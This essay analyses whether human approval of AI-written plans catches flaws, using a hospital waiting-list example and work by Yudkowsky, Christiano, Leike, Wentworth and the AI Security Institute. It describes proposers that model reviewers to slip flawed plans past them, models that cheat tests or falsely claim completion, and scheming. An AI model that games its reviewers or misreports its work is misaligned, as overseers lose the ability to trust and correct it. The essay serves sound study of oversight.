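# Human approval of an AI-written plan before it is carried out: can reviewers catch a misspecified optimiser's proposal?

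## What is a human approval gate, and what would it have to catch?

A human approval gate is a rule that nobody may carry out a plan until a designated person or group has read it and agreed to it. Institutions have long applied such rules to plans written by people, as when a planning committee reviews a building or an ethics board reviews a drug trial. Developers and governments now apply them to plans written by AI systems. The gate is appealing as a safeguard because it does not seem to depend on the system being sound. If the designers have given the system the wrong goal, reviewers can still reject its plan, but only if they notice the problem.

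An optimiser is a system that searches many options for the one that scores highest on its objective, the measure of success people have set for it. A satnav, for example, searches for the route with the shortest travel time. An objective is misspecified when it omits or mismeasures something that the people who set it care about. A plan describes actions to take, usually with a forecast of their results. The proposer writes the plan, and the reviewer can approve or reject it.

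### A shorter waiting list

Suppose a government asks an AI system to shorten hospital waiting lists. The objective is the number of names on the lists at the end of the year, the lower the better. From month to month the number obeys simple bookkeeping:

names next month = names this month + new referrals − patients treated − names removed

Suppose a waiting list has 100,000 names, with 10,000 new referrals and 10,000 treatments a month, so its length stays constant. One plan is to hire staff and treat an extra 1,000 patients a month, which cuts the list to 88,000 after a year. Another plan leaves the hospitals as they are but requires family doctors to fill in a longer form, provide two test results and get written advice from a specialist before referring anyone. Referrals fall by a fifth, to 8,000 a month, and the list falls to 76,000 after a year. The optimiser picks the change to referrals,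 which scores better and probably costs less.

If every patient whom the new rules kept off the list needed hospital care, 24,000 people are ill at home and missing from the figures, and the number waiting for care is still 100,000. In practice, some of the 24,000 would not have needed hospital care, so the plan is hard to dismiss at a glance. Health services do tighten referral rules for good reasons, and the forecast for the list looks the same whether the reasons are good or bad.

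*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes the general form of the error. It represents what people value as a sum of hundreds of components, U1(x), U2(x) and so on. A designer trying to give these to a machine might manage rough copies of the first ten, V1 to V10. Some of the trouble comes from copies that fit badly, as when a count of names stands in for prompt treatment. The larger trouble comes from the components left out entirely, because a system that maximises the ten copies will sacrifice the rest for any gain in its score, however small. In the waiting-list case, the omitted components include the interests of people who gave up seeking a referral.

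The referral plan can cause harm without containing anything false. Its forecast is correct, and every step may be lawful. The harm lies in a quantity that the plan need not include, so a minister who reads it has to supply that quantity from her own knowledge of how patients and doctors behave. If she misses it, she may give a false approval, which is approval of a plan the reviewer would have rejected had they understood its consequences. An approval is not false just because the plan turned out badly, as when an epidemic wrecks a sensible plan. Nor is it false if the minister understands that sick people will drop out of the count and signs anyway because she wants the headline. In that case the fault lies with her rather than with the gate.

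### What a veto can and cannot do

A human approval gate gives the reviewer a veto. In the simplest version, the optimiser searches its options and proposes the one that scores highest, and the plan is carried out only if the reviewer approves it. Otherwise, things stay as they were. This guarantees that a reviewer who understands the plan never ends up with something they think is worse than the status quo. They don't need to know how the optimiser works or to have written down everything they value. They only have to recognise a bad plan when they see it, which requires much less of them than specifying a good objective in advance.

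This arrangement also limits the ministers to accepting or refusing the plan they are shown. Suppose the search also found a plan to run operating theatres at weekends, which the ministers would have much preferred but which scored slightly worse. Vetoing the referral plan does not let them choose the weekend plan. If they refuse the referral plan, they keep the old list, and if they send the system back with the same objective, they get the next-highest scorer, which may well be the referral plan with a shorter form. A refusal by itself carries one bit of information. Unless somebody works out why the plan was bad and changes the measure, the search will keep favouring the same kind of plan.

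Repeated submissions also make a gate more likely to fail. If reviewers catch a certain kind of flaw nine times in ten, and a proposer submits ten variants with that flaw, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, assuming the chances are independent. Learning from earlier refusals helps real reviewers, but they also tire of the subject.

A veto also doesn't reveal what the plan omits. The minister can refuse because she suspects an omission, but she has to come to that suspicion herself. Refusal has a downside too, because patients go on waiting while she deliberates. A gate that blocked every plan would stop all the bad ones but would be useless.

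### Three kinds of proposer

How much a reviewer can catch depends on what the proposer was optimising when it wrote the plan.

An indifferent proposer is the favourable case for the reviewer. Its search scores options only by the length of the list, without predicting how ministers will react. Such a system might bluntly describe its plan as raising the threshold for referral, with an expected fall of 20 per cent. Because the search does not favour plans with hidden flaws, some flaws will be in plain sight.

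Developers adjust an approval-trained proposer, over many rounds, towards the outputs that human raters approve. If earlier raters rejected drafts that mentioned raising a threshold and approved drafts that mentioned a single consistent referral pathway, training would strengthen whatever produced the second kind of draft. This can happen without the system having any representation of a minister or any aim of misleading one. Some of this pressure is healthy, since raters reject many plans because the plans are bad. But the pressure depends on what raters noticed, and they may not have noticed the 24,000 missing patients.

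A reviewer-modelling proposer predicts what the reviewer will ask and what they will miss, and uses those predictions to search for a plan that will pass review and still score well. If it predicts that ministers will worry about cancer, it might exempt cancer referrals. If it predicts that officials will watch the national totals for a few well-known conditions, it might put the burden on conditions for which nobody collects good figures.

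Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued over how easily a well-meant design could end up in this last case, in the discussion attached to the *Task-directed AGI* entry on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Christiano described a system that consults a human only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the human would have answered. He claimed that it could fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or if a version that always asked would have failed as well. Yudkowsky replied that accurate prediction does not help when the human would approve a proposal by mistake, because optimisation elsewhere in the system may select exactly the proposal that the human would approve and that would then kill them. Christiano granted the related point that something could go wrong if plans were optimised to escape being classed as objectionable,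 but he thought that a sensible design would never do that.

So their disagreement is about whether designers can keep the reviewer's reaction out of what the search maximises. Arbital lists a version of this among its unsolved problems: how a system can explain itself to its programmers without treating their response as a score. Christiano's own claim also matters for gates, because a system that imitates its reviewers' approval reproduces their false approvals along with the sound ones.

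### Where the idea came from

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay already contained the idea that a person should look before an AI system acts irrevocably. He proposed that the first superintelligent system should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and should act on the result. He then asked what would happen if this procedure worked as designed but still harmed people. The programmers might look at the predicted outcome first, or they might appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at it and return one bit, 1 or 0.

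Yudkowsky had doubts about this, but he worried about false rejection, the opposite of the worry about the waiting list. He wrote that if Americans of 1800 were shown the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would recoil at interracial marriage. Any future that has improved enough will contain something that horrifies people in the present, so a judge who vetoes whatever horrifies him would reject it. Yet Yudkowsky was no happier with launching the system unseen, and his working rule was to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. He left the question open, adding that a Last Judge would be difficult to set up safely. Elsewhere in the essay he argued that preventing an outcome should require less agreement than steering towards a particular one. That is a fair defence of vetoes in general, because people can know enough to reject an outcome without knowing what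 should happen instead.

A later LessWrong essay, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, considers a stronger version, which gives the off switch to an idealised version of a real person, computed by a procedure the designers choose. It argues that even this would not settle which goal the AI should aim at, or make that question less urgent. The switch might malfunction, or reckless people who were sure of their goal might remove it. A careful team racing a rival might also disable the switch after it had been triggered several times, reasonably but wrongly concluding that it was broken.

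In the essay's main case, the designers are mistaken about what a human mind is, and the procedure for idealising a man called Steve produces a mind that knows it did not come from a human. This mind is uneasy about interfering with anything humans have started, so it approves. Steve does not see the flaw, so he raises no objection, and the flaw does not count as a problem under the AI's goal.

An invented case like this shows that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Its structure, though, is quite ordinary. The ministers who chose the number of names as the objective presumably believed the list measures need. They bring the same belief to the plan, and a check that shares an error with what it checks will let that error through. The essay does not oppose having a judge. It compares the judge to a seatbelt, which is dangerous only if the driver thinks it makes crashes harmless.

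The most direct case for human review came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky distinguished "tool AI" from AI that acts as an agent. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. A far more capable tool could likewise calculate which action would best serve a stated aim, then summarise the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would also score well. An agent would perform the same calculation and then carry out the action. A user who sees the alternatives can do more than veto the plan. A minister, for example, might find the weekend theatres lower in the ranking, and could also change the aim and ask again.

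Yudkowsky argued the same year, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, that driving directions are an unusually easy case, because the driver knows what makes a route good and a map can show nearly all of it. A plan for a disease or an economy has more consequences than anyone could read, so the system has to select which ones to report. To select the ones that matter to the user, it needs much of the knowledge of human values whose absence made it dangerous. He had argued earlier, in a reply about AI systems that only answer questions, that such a system must still search for its answers and decide how to think about them, so it optimises whether or not it acts on the result. In the waiting list example, the tool would give an honest summary and real alternatives, but it would rank all the alternatives by the number of names on the list.

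The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed human approval of an AI's plans in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished between oracles, which only answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next; and sovereigns, which act on their own in pursuit of long-range aims. A genie or a sovereign could have a preview function that describes what it is about to do. Later in the book, he included "ratification" among the choices a designer has to make: whether humans should review the AI's plans before they take effect and, if so, by what procedure.

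Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for a reading group on the book, that a genie previewing an outcome has to summarise, because the future is too large to describe fully in a conversation. If its model of human values is mostly right, whatever would spoil the outcome is probably a subtle detail that people will notice only if the genie points it out. A preview therefore helps in a middle range of cases, where the system represents some feature of the outcome and is uncertain whether people would mind. If its model of their values is wrong in a way it can't detect, it has no basis for flagging the problem. For example, a waiting-list system with no variable for people who gave up on a referral could not flag a plan's effect on them. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong's "siren worlds", possible futures built to look good on inspection while being bad, are a more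 severe version of the same problem.

One response is to keep the plans small. The system that Arbital describes takes limited orders, reports its plan and the probable consequences for checking, acts, and then waits while people review the results and decide what to ask for next. A bounded task has fewer consequences to summarise, and a mistake shows up before the next order. A trial of the new referral rules in one district would work this way, if someone also counted the patients who never got referred. But this approach takes up people's time. Christiano objected that a system which needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision soon becomes impractical, and Grace noted that closely supervised systems may lose out to more autonomous ones, especially where the supervision exists mainly to prevent unlikely disasters.

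### Gates in use

Approval gates are most common today in software development. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They found that 15 asked users to approve or reject individual operations as the agent worked. Most of these requests concern a single step, such as running a command or writing a file. Some products also require approval before the whole job is carried out. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code, proposes changes, and edits nothing until the user accepts the plan.

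Wang and colleagues think that this kind of human participation is indispensable. They argue that users give vague instructions, such as "fix this bug", and only the user can settle what they meant. A second AI model judging the first would have to guess, and an attacker could fool it too. They also take the spread of approval prompts across independently built products as a sign that people provide a reliability that automated checks do not. The argument about intentions is good, but it is weaker when applied to consequences, because a minister who knows exactly what she wants may still be a poor judge of what a referral form will do to 24,000 people. Wide adoption shows that companies chose to ship the prompts, but not that the prompts stop bad actions. Wang and colleagues themselves describe users who face dozens of prompts in a session and turn into "OK-button machines".

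The EU's AI Act generally requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which is looser than an approval gate. Under Article 14, the makers of these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

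These duties were to apply from August 2026 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2027 to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act's list includes systems that help a public authority decide who is eligible for health services. A system that drafts a national plan for ministers does not obviously belong on the list, although such a plan could affect far more patients.

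AI developers have also begun to put gates in front of their own work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

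卜淑情's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes an approval procedure in which someone who didn't write the safety case writes a dissent report looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. Even after approval, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

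This gate is related to the one in the waiting-list case, but here the proposers are people and they submit an argument about a training run. It addresses two weaknesses of a bare veto. The dissent report assigns someone to look for what the argument leaves out, and the automatic pause allows for the possibility that the approval was a mistake. The separate vetoes add protection to the extent that the leaders overlook different things, but all the leaders start from the same document.

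OpenAI has since extended the approach. Its Control Room, a central system for stopping models, requires an approved safety justification for any research task in which a model acts as an agent, as The Insider reported in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. For frontier research, every request to a model is also blocked if the Control Room goes down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back. OpenAI's staff could test that model, whereas ministers reviewing a referral plan have only a description to go on.

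OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed that every company should prove its safeguards are adequate each time its models are about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not say who would enforce this. They want limits because, they argue, even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. That concern applies to any gate that relies on a human reader.

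## Is it easier to check a plan than to write one?

An approval gate is practical only if reviewers can judge a plan with much less effort than it took to write. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a couple of minutes by confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives another example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly tell whether it works. If plans are also much easier to check than to write, a minister can supervise a system that plans far better than she does.

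### Quick to check, slow to solve

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking a plan is easier than writing one. Suppose a hospital has to fit 40 operations into 10 theatre sessions, and some pairs of operations cannot share a session because they need the same surgeon or machine. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to assign the operations, but a clerk checking a finished timetable has to look at 780 pairs at most.

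Problems like this, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, belong to a class called NP. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly. (Strictly, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a workable timetable exists.) "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. Trying every timetable is far slower, because each extra operation multiplies the possibilities by ten. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P, which means that a computer can check a solution to them quickly but cannot find one quickly.

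In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike extended the idea beyond computing. Leike then worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wanted AI systems to take over much of alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating the results, and he argued that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. For example, football crowds can see who is winning, though few of them could play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can judge their staff's work in a fraction of the time it takes to do.

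Leike's most measurable example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them (0.25² + 0.75²), mostly because both would reject. Committees with the same blind spots will also agree on the same mistakes. Leike drew the modest conclusion that the principle seems to hold at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

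He also gave an example of a product that buyers evaluate badly. Nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or even the ingredients that their makers claim, but finding out takes laboratory equipment, so most people can only take them and see how they feel. A minister reading a plan for the health service can check whether the forecast meets her target, just as a shopper can check whether a phone has a bigger screen. But like the supplement buyer, she can't tell everything that matters by looking, because the document doesn't show what the plan will do to people it doesn't mention.

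### A claim about every consequence

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people are wrong to infer from P and NP that checking is easy in general, because NP is defined to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample. Writing a program that halts (eventually finishes) is trivial, since a single instruction to print "hello" will do, but no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

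Several people who commented on the post objected that a reviewer only has to judge the program submitted, not every possible program, and can reject it if it doesn't obviously halt, or require a proof that it does. This is a good reply, and it suits approval gates particularly well, since a minister may refuse a plan simply because she can't follow it. One commenter noted that many websites already work this way. They don't let users post raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to verify that it's harmless. Instead, they accept a simpler format that can do less damage.

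Wentworth answered that verification is hard when something must hold in every case, and harder when there is an adversary. To confirm that software is secure, a verifier has to consider every input an attacker might try, while the attacker needs only one that works. Someone writing secure software can stick to methods they understand, but someone checking it has to deal with whatever the writer chose.

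The approval of a plan involves two claims that differ in the same way:

- The plan reaches its target.
- For every consequence of the plan, that consequence is acceptable.

A proposer can support the claim about the target with a short argument, such as the bookkeeping for the waiting list, but no comparably short argument supports the claim about every consequence. A single unacceptable consequence refutes that claim, and anyone shown the consequence may see the problem at once, but a reviewer who finds none may have looked in the wrong places. Similarly, one workable hospital timetable disproves the statement "no workable timetable exists", but confirming the statement may mean ruling out all 10⁴⁰ candidates. Problems whose "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly belong to a class called co-NP, and a commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that checking a plan for hidden dangers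 is closer to co-NP than to NP.

Searching for a plan's bad consequences can be as hard as writing the plan. To discover that a longer referral form will keep sick people away from hospital, a reviewer has to work out how family doctors respond to paperwork and what patients do when nobody refers them. A good planner would need the same understanding. People also react to one another's reactions, so the reviewer has many possible sequences of events to consider. Unlike the clerk with the timetable, who has a complete list of which operations clash, the minister has no complete list of what she would find unacceptable.

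The analogy is limited because P, NP and co-NP describe how worst-case difficulty grows as problems get larger, and they don't determine how hard one particular plan is to review. A proposal to repaint the wards has few consequences, and an experienced official could go through most of them in an afternoon. Plans that change how large numbers of people behave are harder to review.

### If somebody points out the flaw

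Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to this question. His best guess is that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, and that people can therefore delegate work safely in some deep and general sense. A commenter discussing the halting example defended a similar position, arguing that it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. The commenter had looked at entries in a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. If this holds for plans, a reviewer would only need a good critic, which could be another AI system.

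In the referral plan, for example, the minister would understand within seconds if an adviser told her that sick people would drop out of the count. Wentworth doubted that flaws are always so easy to recognise. If people can't recognise a flaw even after somebody explains it, they won't record it as an example, so the lack of recorded examples is weak evidence that no such flaws exist. He also pointed to juries, which make many mistakes even though they hear each side attack the other's case. Another commenter noted that juries also go wrong for other reasons, such as ignoring the official criteria.

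The defender of easy verification had a strong answer for software, where someone who can't follow an expert's reasoning about a security hole can watch the expert use it to break in. A minister can't get that kind of proof before she signs. If one adviser predicts that patients will go without care and another denies it, she has to decide whom to believe. Even if a critic is right about every flaw it reports, fixing them all doesn't establish that none remain, as another commenter noted.

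### Plans from a far more capable system

In *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argues that people could not check any plan that is both decisive and dangerous to carry out unchecked. He is considering systems that are more capable than people in whatever field they work in, and whose plans take effect in a real world that people only partly understand. He was particularly concerned with what he calls a pivotal act, a step drastic enough to prevent anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't already carry out such a plan, he argues, the system must have found it by working out something they don't know, so their own knowledge won't be enough to predict everything the plan will do.

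He compares the reviewers to thirteenth-century people shown a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they don't know.

This argument doesn't show that reviewers can't find out what they don't already know. Readers can check a mathematical proof line by line even if it contains an idea that none of them would have had. Leike's example of a safe and useful AI system is a theorem prover, because a mechanical checker can verify each of its proofs without knowing how the system found it. People in the thirteenth century could also have learned what the air conditioner did by building it and feeling the air.

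That test would have confirmed only that the machine cools a room. It would not have revealed that many twentieth-century air conditioners contained refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer when they leaked. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore much more convincing about a plan's side effects than about whether the plan reaches its target. Leike accepted a version of the problem for medicines. An AI system might predict how a drug affects the body without being able to explain why. People would then have to run trials, which would miss side effects that develop very slowly. He thought his methods would work badly there. More generally, if a system relies on an intuition that it can't support with evidence, he would discard the work and accept a less efficient alternative.

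The two men disagree in large part because they have different systems in mind. Leike wants one about as good as people at alignment research, and he expects experts in that field to be able to read its work. By the time he wrote *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he had moved to Anthropic and become more optimistic, partly because simple changes to training had made its models behave much better. But he described this as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce. He wrote that many current methods won't work in the same way once people can't, and that this problem is unsolved.

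### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Most work that people give to AI systems is harder to judge than a sudoku and easier to judge than a plan to save the world. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines why some of this work is so hard to review. It uses Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as discussing what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

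A reviewer may be able to judge a fuzzy task well. People are good at telling whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down an exact rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps when their errors are random, because the errors tend to cancel out, but not when they all err in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

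The paper concerns AI systems that do safety research on their own successors. Their research contributes to an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be confidently wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone. They give five reasons why errors in AI-written research should be harder to spot than errors in human research.

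One problem is optimisation pressure, because training removes only the mistakes that raters notice, as with the approval-trained proposer. The systems may also make alien mistakes, which reviewers don't expect because a person would be unlikely to make them. In the paper's example, an AI doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. Some arguments may also rest on concepts that people can't follow at all. A single plan submitted to a minister could have all three problems.

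The remaining reasons, volume and correlation, concern large bodies of evidence. AI systems can produce research so quickly that reviewers have to rush, and the more studies there are, the harder it is to see how they depend on one another. Copies of one model also have the same training, so they may make the same errors. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and they all miss the danger when that assumption is false, the chance is at least 5 per cent. A minister would face the same problem if one system had written the referral plan, the clinical risk assessment and the report on how the rules would affect poorer patients.

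Bowkis and colleagues have not measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI-written research than in human research. They do cite bad behaviour in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. But testers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their prediction is about harder work, where there may be no test to run.

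The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position in between in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and he worries more about the rest. The distinction is sensible but hard to maintain because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, even an apparently crisp experiment involves judgements about what to look for and how to present the result. No one has found a reliable way to train systems for the hard cases either. Leike reported in 2026 that his team had spent a good part of the previous year on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and that they didn't really know why.

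### Plans that nobody can undo

The usual reply is that nobody has to get everything right the first time. Iteration was one of Leike's main reasons for optimism in 2022. If people have a system that works at all, and some way to measure whether each change improves it, they can correct its faults as they go. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has mostly progressed this way, although it works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. But they warn that an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

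*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a frequent trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Carrying out a plan in full and measuring the results is the most direct way to learn what it does, but also the most dangerous. Safer methods test a substitute, such as a small trial or a simulation, and somebody then has to make another fuzzy judgement about how far the results carry over to the full plan.

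The government could undo the referral plan by scrapping the form and letting the missing patients join the list, but that wouldn't save a patient whose cancer had become incurable in the meantime. The government also might not notice anything wrong. If it judges the plan by the number of names, it will see the list fall to 76,000 as promised and may well tighten the rules again, making the error worse by pursuing the same misspecified objective.

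A trial in one district would help, but it could miss rare harms. Suppose the trial keeps 2,000 patients off the list, and investigators follow them all and find that none died because of the delay. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, when an event has not occurred in n cases, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Here that is 0.15 per cent, which would mean 36 deaths among 24,000 patients nationally. The trial would also miss any effect that takes longer to appear or occurs only when the whole country changes its rules at once.

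Some plans can't be tested at full scale without taking an irreversible step. If a government closes twenty hospitals and sells the land, it can learn from the result but can't easily reopen them. Iteration therefore works well for plans that can be split into small, reversible steps, as long as somebody measures what matters. For other plans, much more depends on reviewers' judgement before they approve the plan.

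### The referral plan, claim by claim

The minister can check the arithmetic behind the referral plan's forecast in a minute, and her lawyers can tell her whether the department has the power to change the form. The prediction that referrals will fall by a fifth is less certain, and she can't confirm it by reading the plan more carefully. But she can ask what happened in places that introduced similar rules, and a few months of figures would show whether the prediction was right.

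The number of the 24,000 people who need hospital care is less clear-cut, but it can still be estimated. Specialists could read the notes of 400 patients whom doctors in a trial district had decided not to refer. If they concluded that 30 per cent should have gone to hospital, with a sampling error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, the national figure would be between roughly 6,100 and 8,300 people, provided the district was typical. Disagreement among the specialists about some patients would widen the range. The minister would still know much more than she had learned from the plan, but the main obstacle is that somebody has to think of asking for the check.

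This kind of investigation cannot establish that the plan has no unacceptable consequences. Some patients may turn up at emergency departments instead. Some doctors may exaggerate symptoms to get past the form, which would push honest referrals further down the list. Officials could study each of these possibilities once someone had raised it, but they could never be sure they had thought of them all.

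The same is true of plans that people write, and ministers approve those every week. They can do so partly because civil servants share most of a minister's ideas about what would be unacceptable, and drop many bad options before she sees them. An optimiser that scores plans only by the number of names on the list would keep those options in, so the minister would have to catch problems she had never needed to look for.

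## What changes when the plan was selected to win approval?

How often a reviewer is wrong depends on where her plans come from. Suppose that half the plans a minister receives are flawed, and that she approves 90 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the flawed ones. Out of 100 plans, she approves 45 good ones and 5 flawed ones, so 10 per cent of the plans she approves are flawed, compared with 50 per cent of those she receives.

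The reviewer could expect roughly that result from an indifferent proposer, whose flaws are unrelated to what she tends to notice. She can no longer expect it under selection for approval, meaning any process that keeps the plans reviewers like. This may be a search that predicts her reaction, or many rounds of training on what earlier raters preferred.

### Fifty drafts and one reader

Suppose the proposer has an accurate model of the minister and tests its drafts on that model before sending her anything. It has 50 flawed drafts, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past her. The chance that at least one would get past her is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent, and the proposer sends one that would. The minister reads as carefully as ever, but she never sees the drafts that failed the test. If she had to refuse them herself, she would grow suspicious long before the fiftieth.

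The minister's approval then loses its value as evidence. Suppose that in half of all cases the proposer's highest-scoring plan is good, and it sends that plan unchanged. In the other half, all its high-scoring plans are flawed, and it searches 50 drafts for one she will approve. Out of 100 cases, she approves 45 good plans and almost 50 flawed ones, so slightly more than half of the plans she approves are flawed.

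A better reviewer would help, but a larger search could offset the improvement. If she missed only 1 per cent of flawed plans, a search through 50 flawed drafts would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding one she would approve, and a search through 500 would have a 99 per cent chance. Generating 450 more drafts takes little computation, but few reviewers could cut their error rate tenfold.

All these figures assume that the drafts succeed or fail independently. If all 50 share one flaw, and the minister either knows to look for it or doesn't, the chance stays at 10 per cent. If they fall into five groups of ten near-copies, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A proposer has few real alternatives if it can only reword the referral form, but many if it can move the burden between conditions, districts and years. Dependence can also help the proposer, because each draft that the model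 rejects provides information about what the minister looks for. A search that uses this information may need far fewer than 50 attempts.

The proposer's model of the minister may also be wrong. If the real minister would approve only six in ten of the drafts that the model predicts will pass, the chance of a false approval falls to about 60 per cent, which is still six times the rate for a flawed draft picked at random.

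An approval-trained proposer can get a similar advantage without modelling anyone, because the trial and error has already happened during training.

### How good is the top-rated plan?

Those calculations leave out a point in favour of selection, which is that reviewers generally prefer good plans. Choosing the plan they like best therefore selects for quality as well as for their mistakes. To see which effect wins, treat a rating as a sum:

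rating = true value + error

Goodhart's law is the usual warning here: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How far it applies depends on the errors. Suppose that true value and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they are independent. The expected true value of a plan rated r is then

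r × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error) = r ÷ 2

So the top-rated plan is good, but only half as good as it looks. On average, a search that picks the highest rating gives these results:

| Plans searched | Rating of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

As the search widens, the winning plan will fall further short of what the minister expected. But the plan itself also gets better, so it would be a mistake for her to go back to choosing among ten.

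Suppose reviewers also make a second kind of error. One plan in 1,000 happens to contain something that dazzles them, such as a striking story about a single patient, and this adds 20 points to its rating whatever its true value. If a search of 1,000 plans finds exactly one dazzling plan, that plan wins, and its expected true value is 0, the same as a plan drawn at random. A search of a million plans finds about 1,000 dazzling ones and picks the best-rated, which has a true value of about 2.3, compared with 3.4 without this second error. The larger search finds a better plan because every dazzling plan gets the same bonus, so differences in true value still affect which of them wins.

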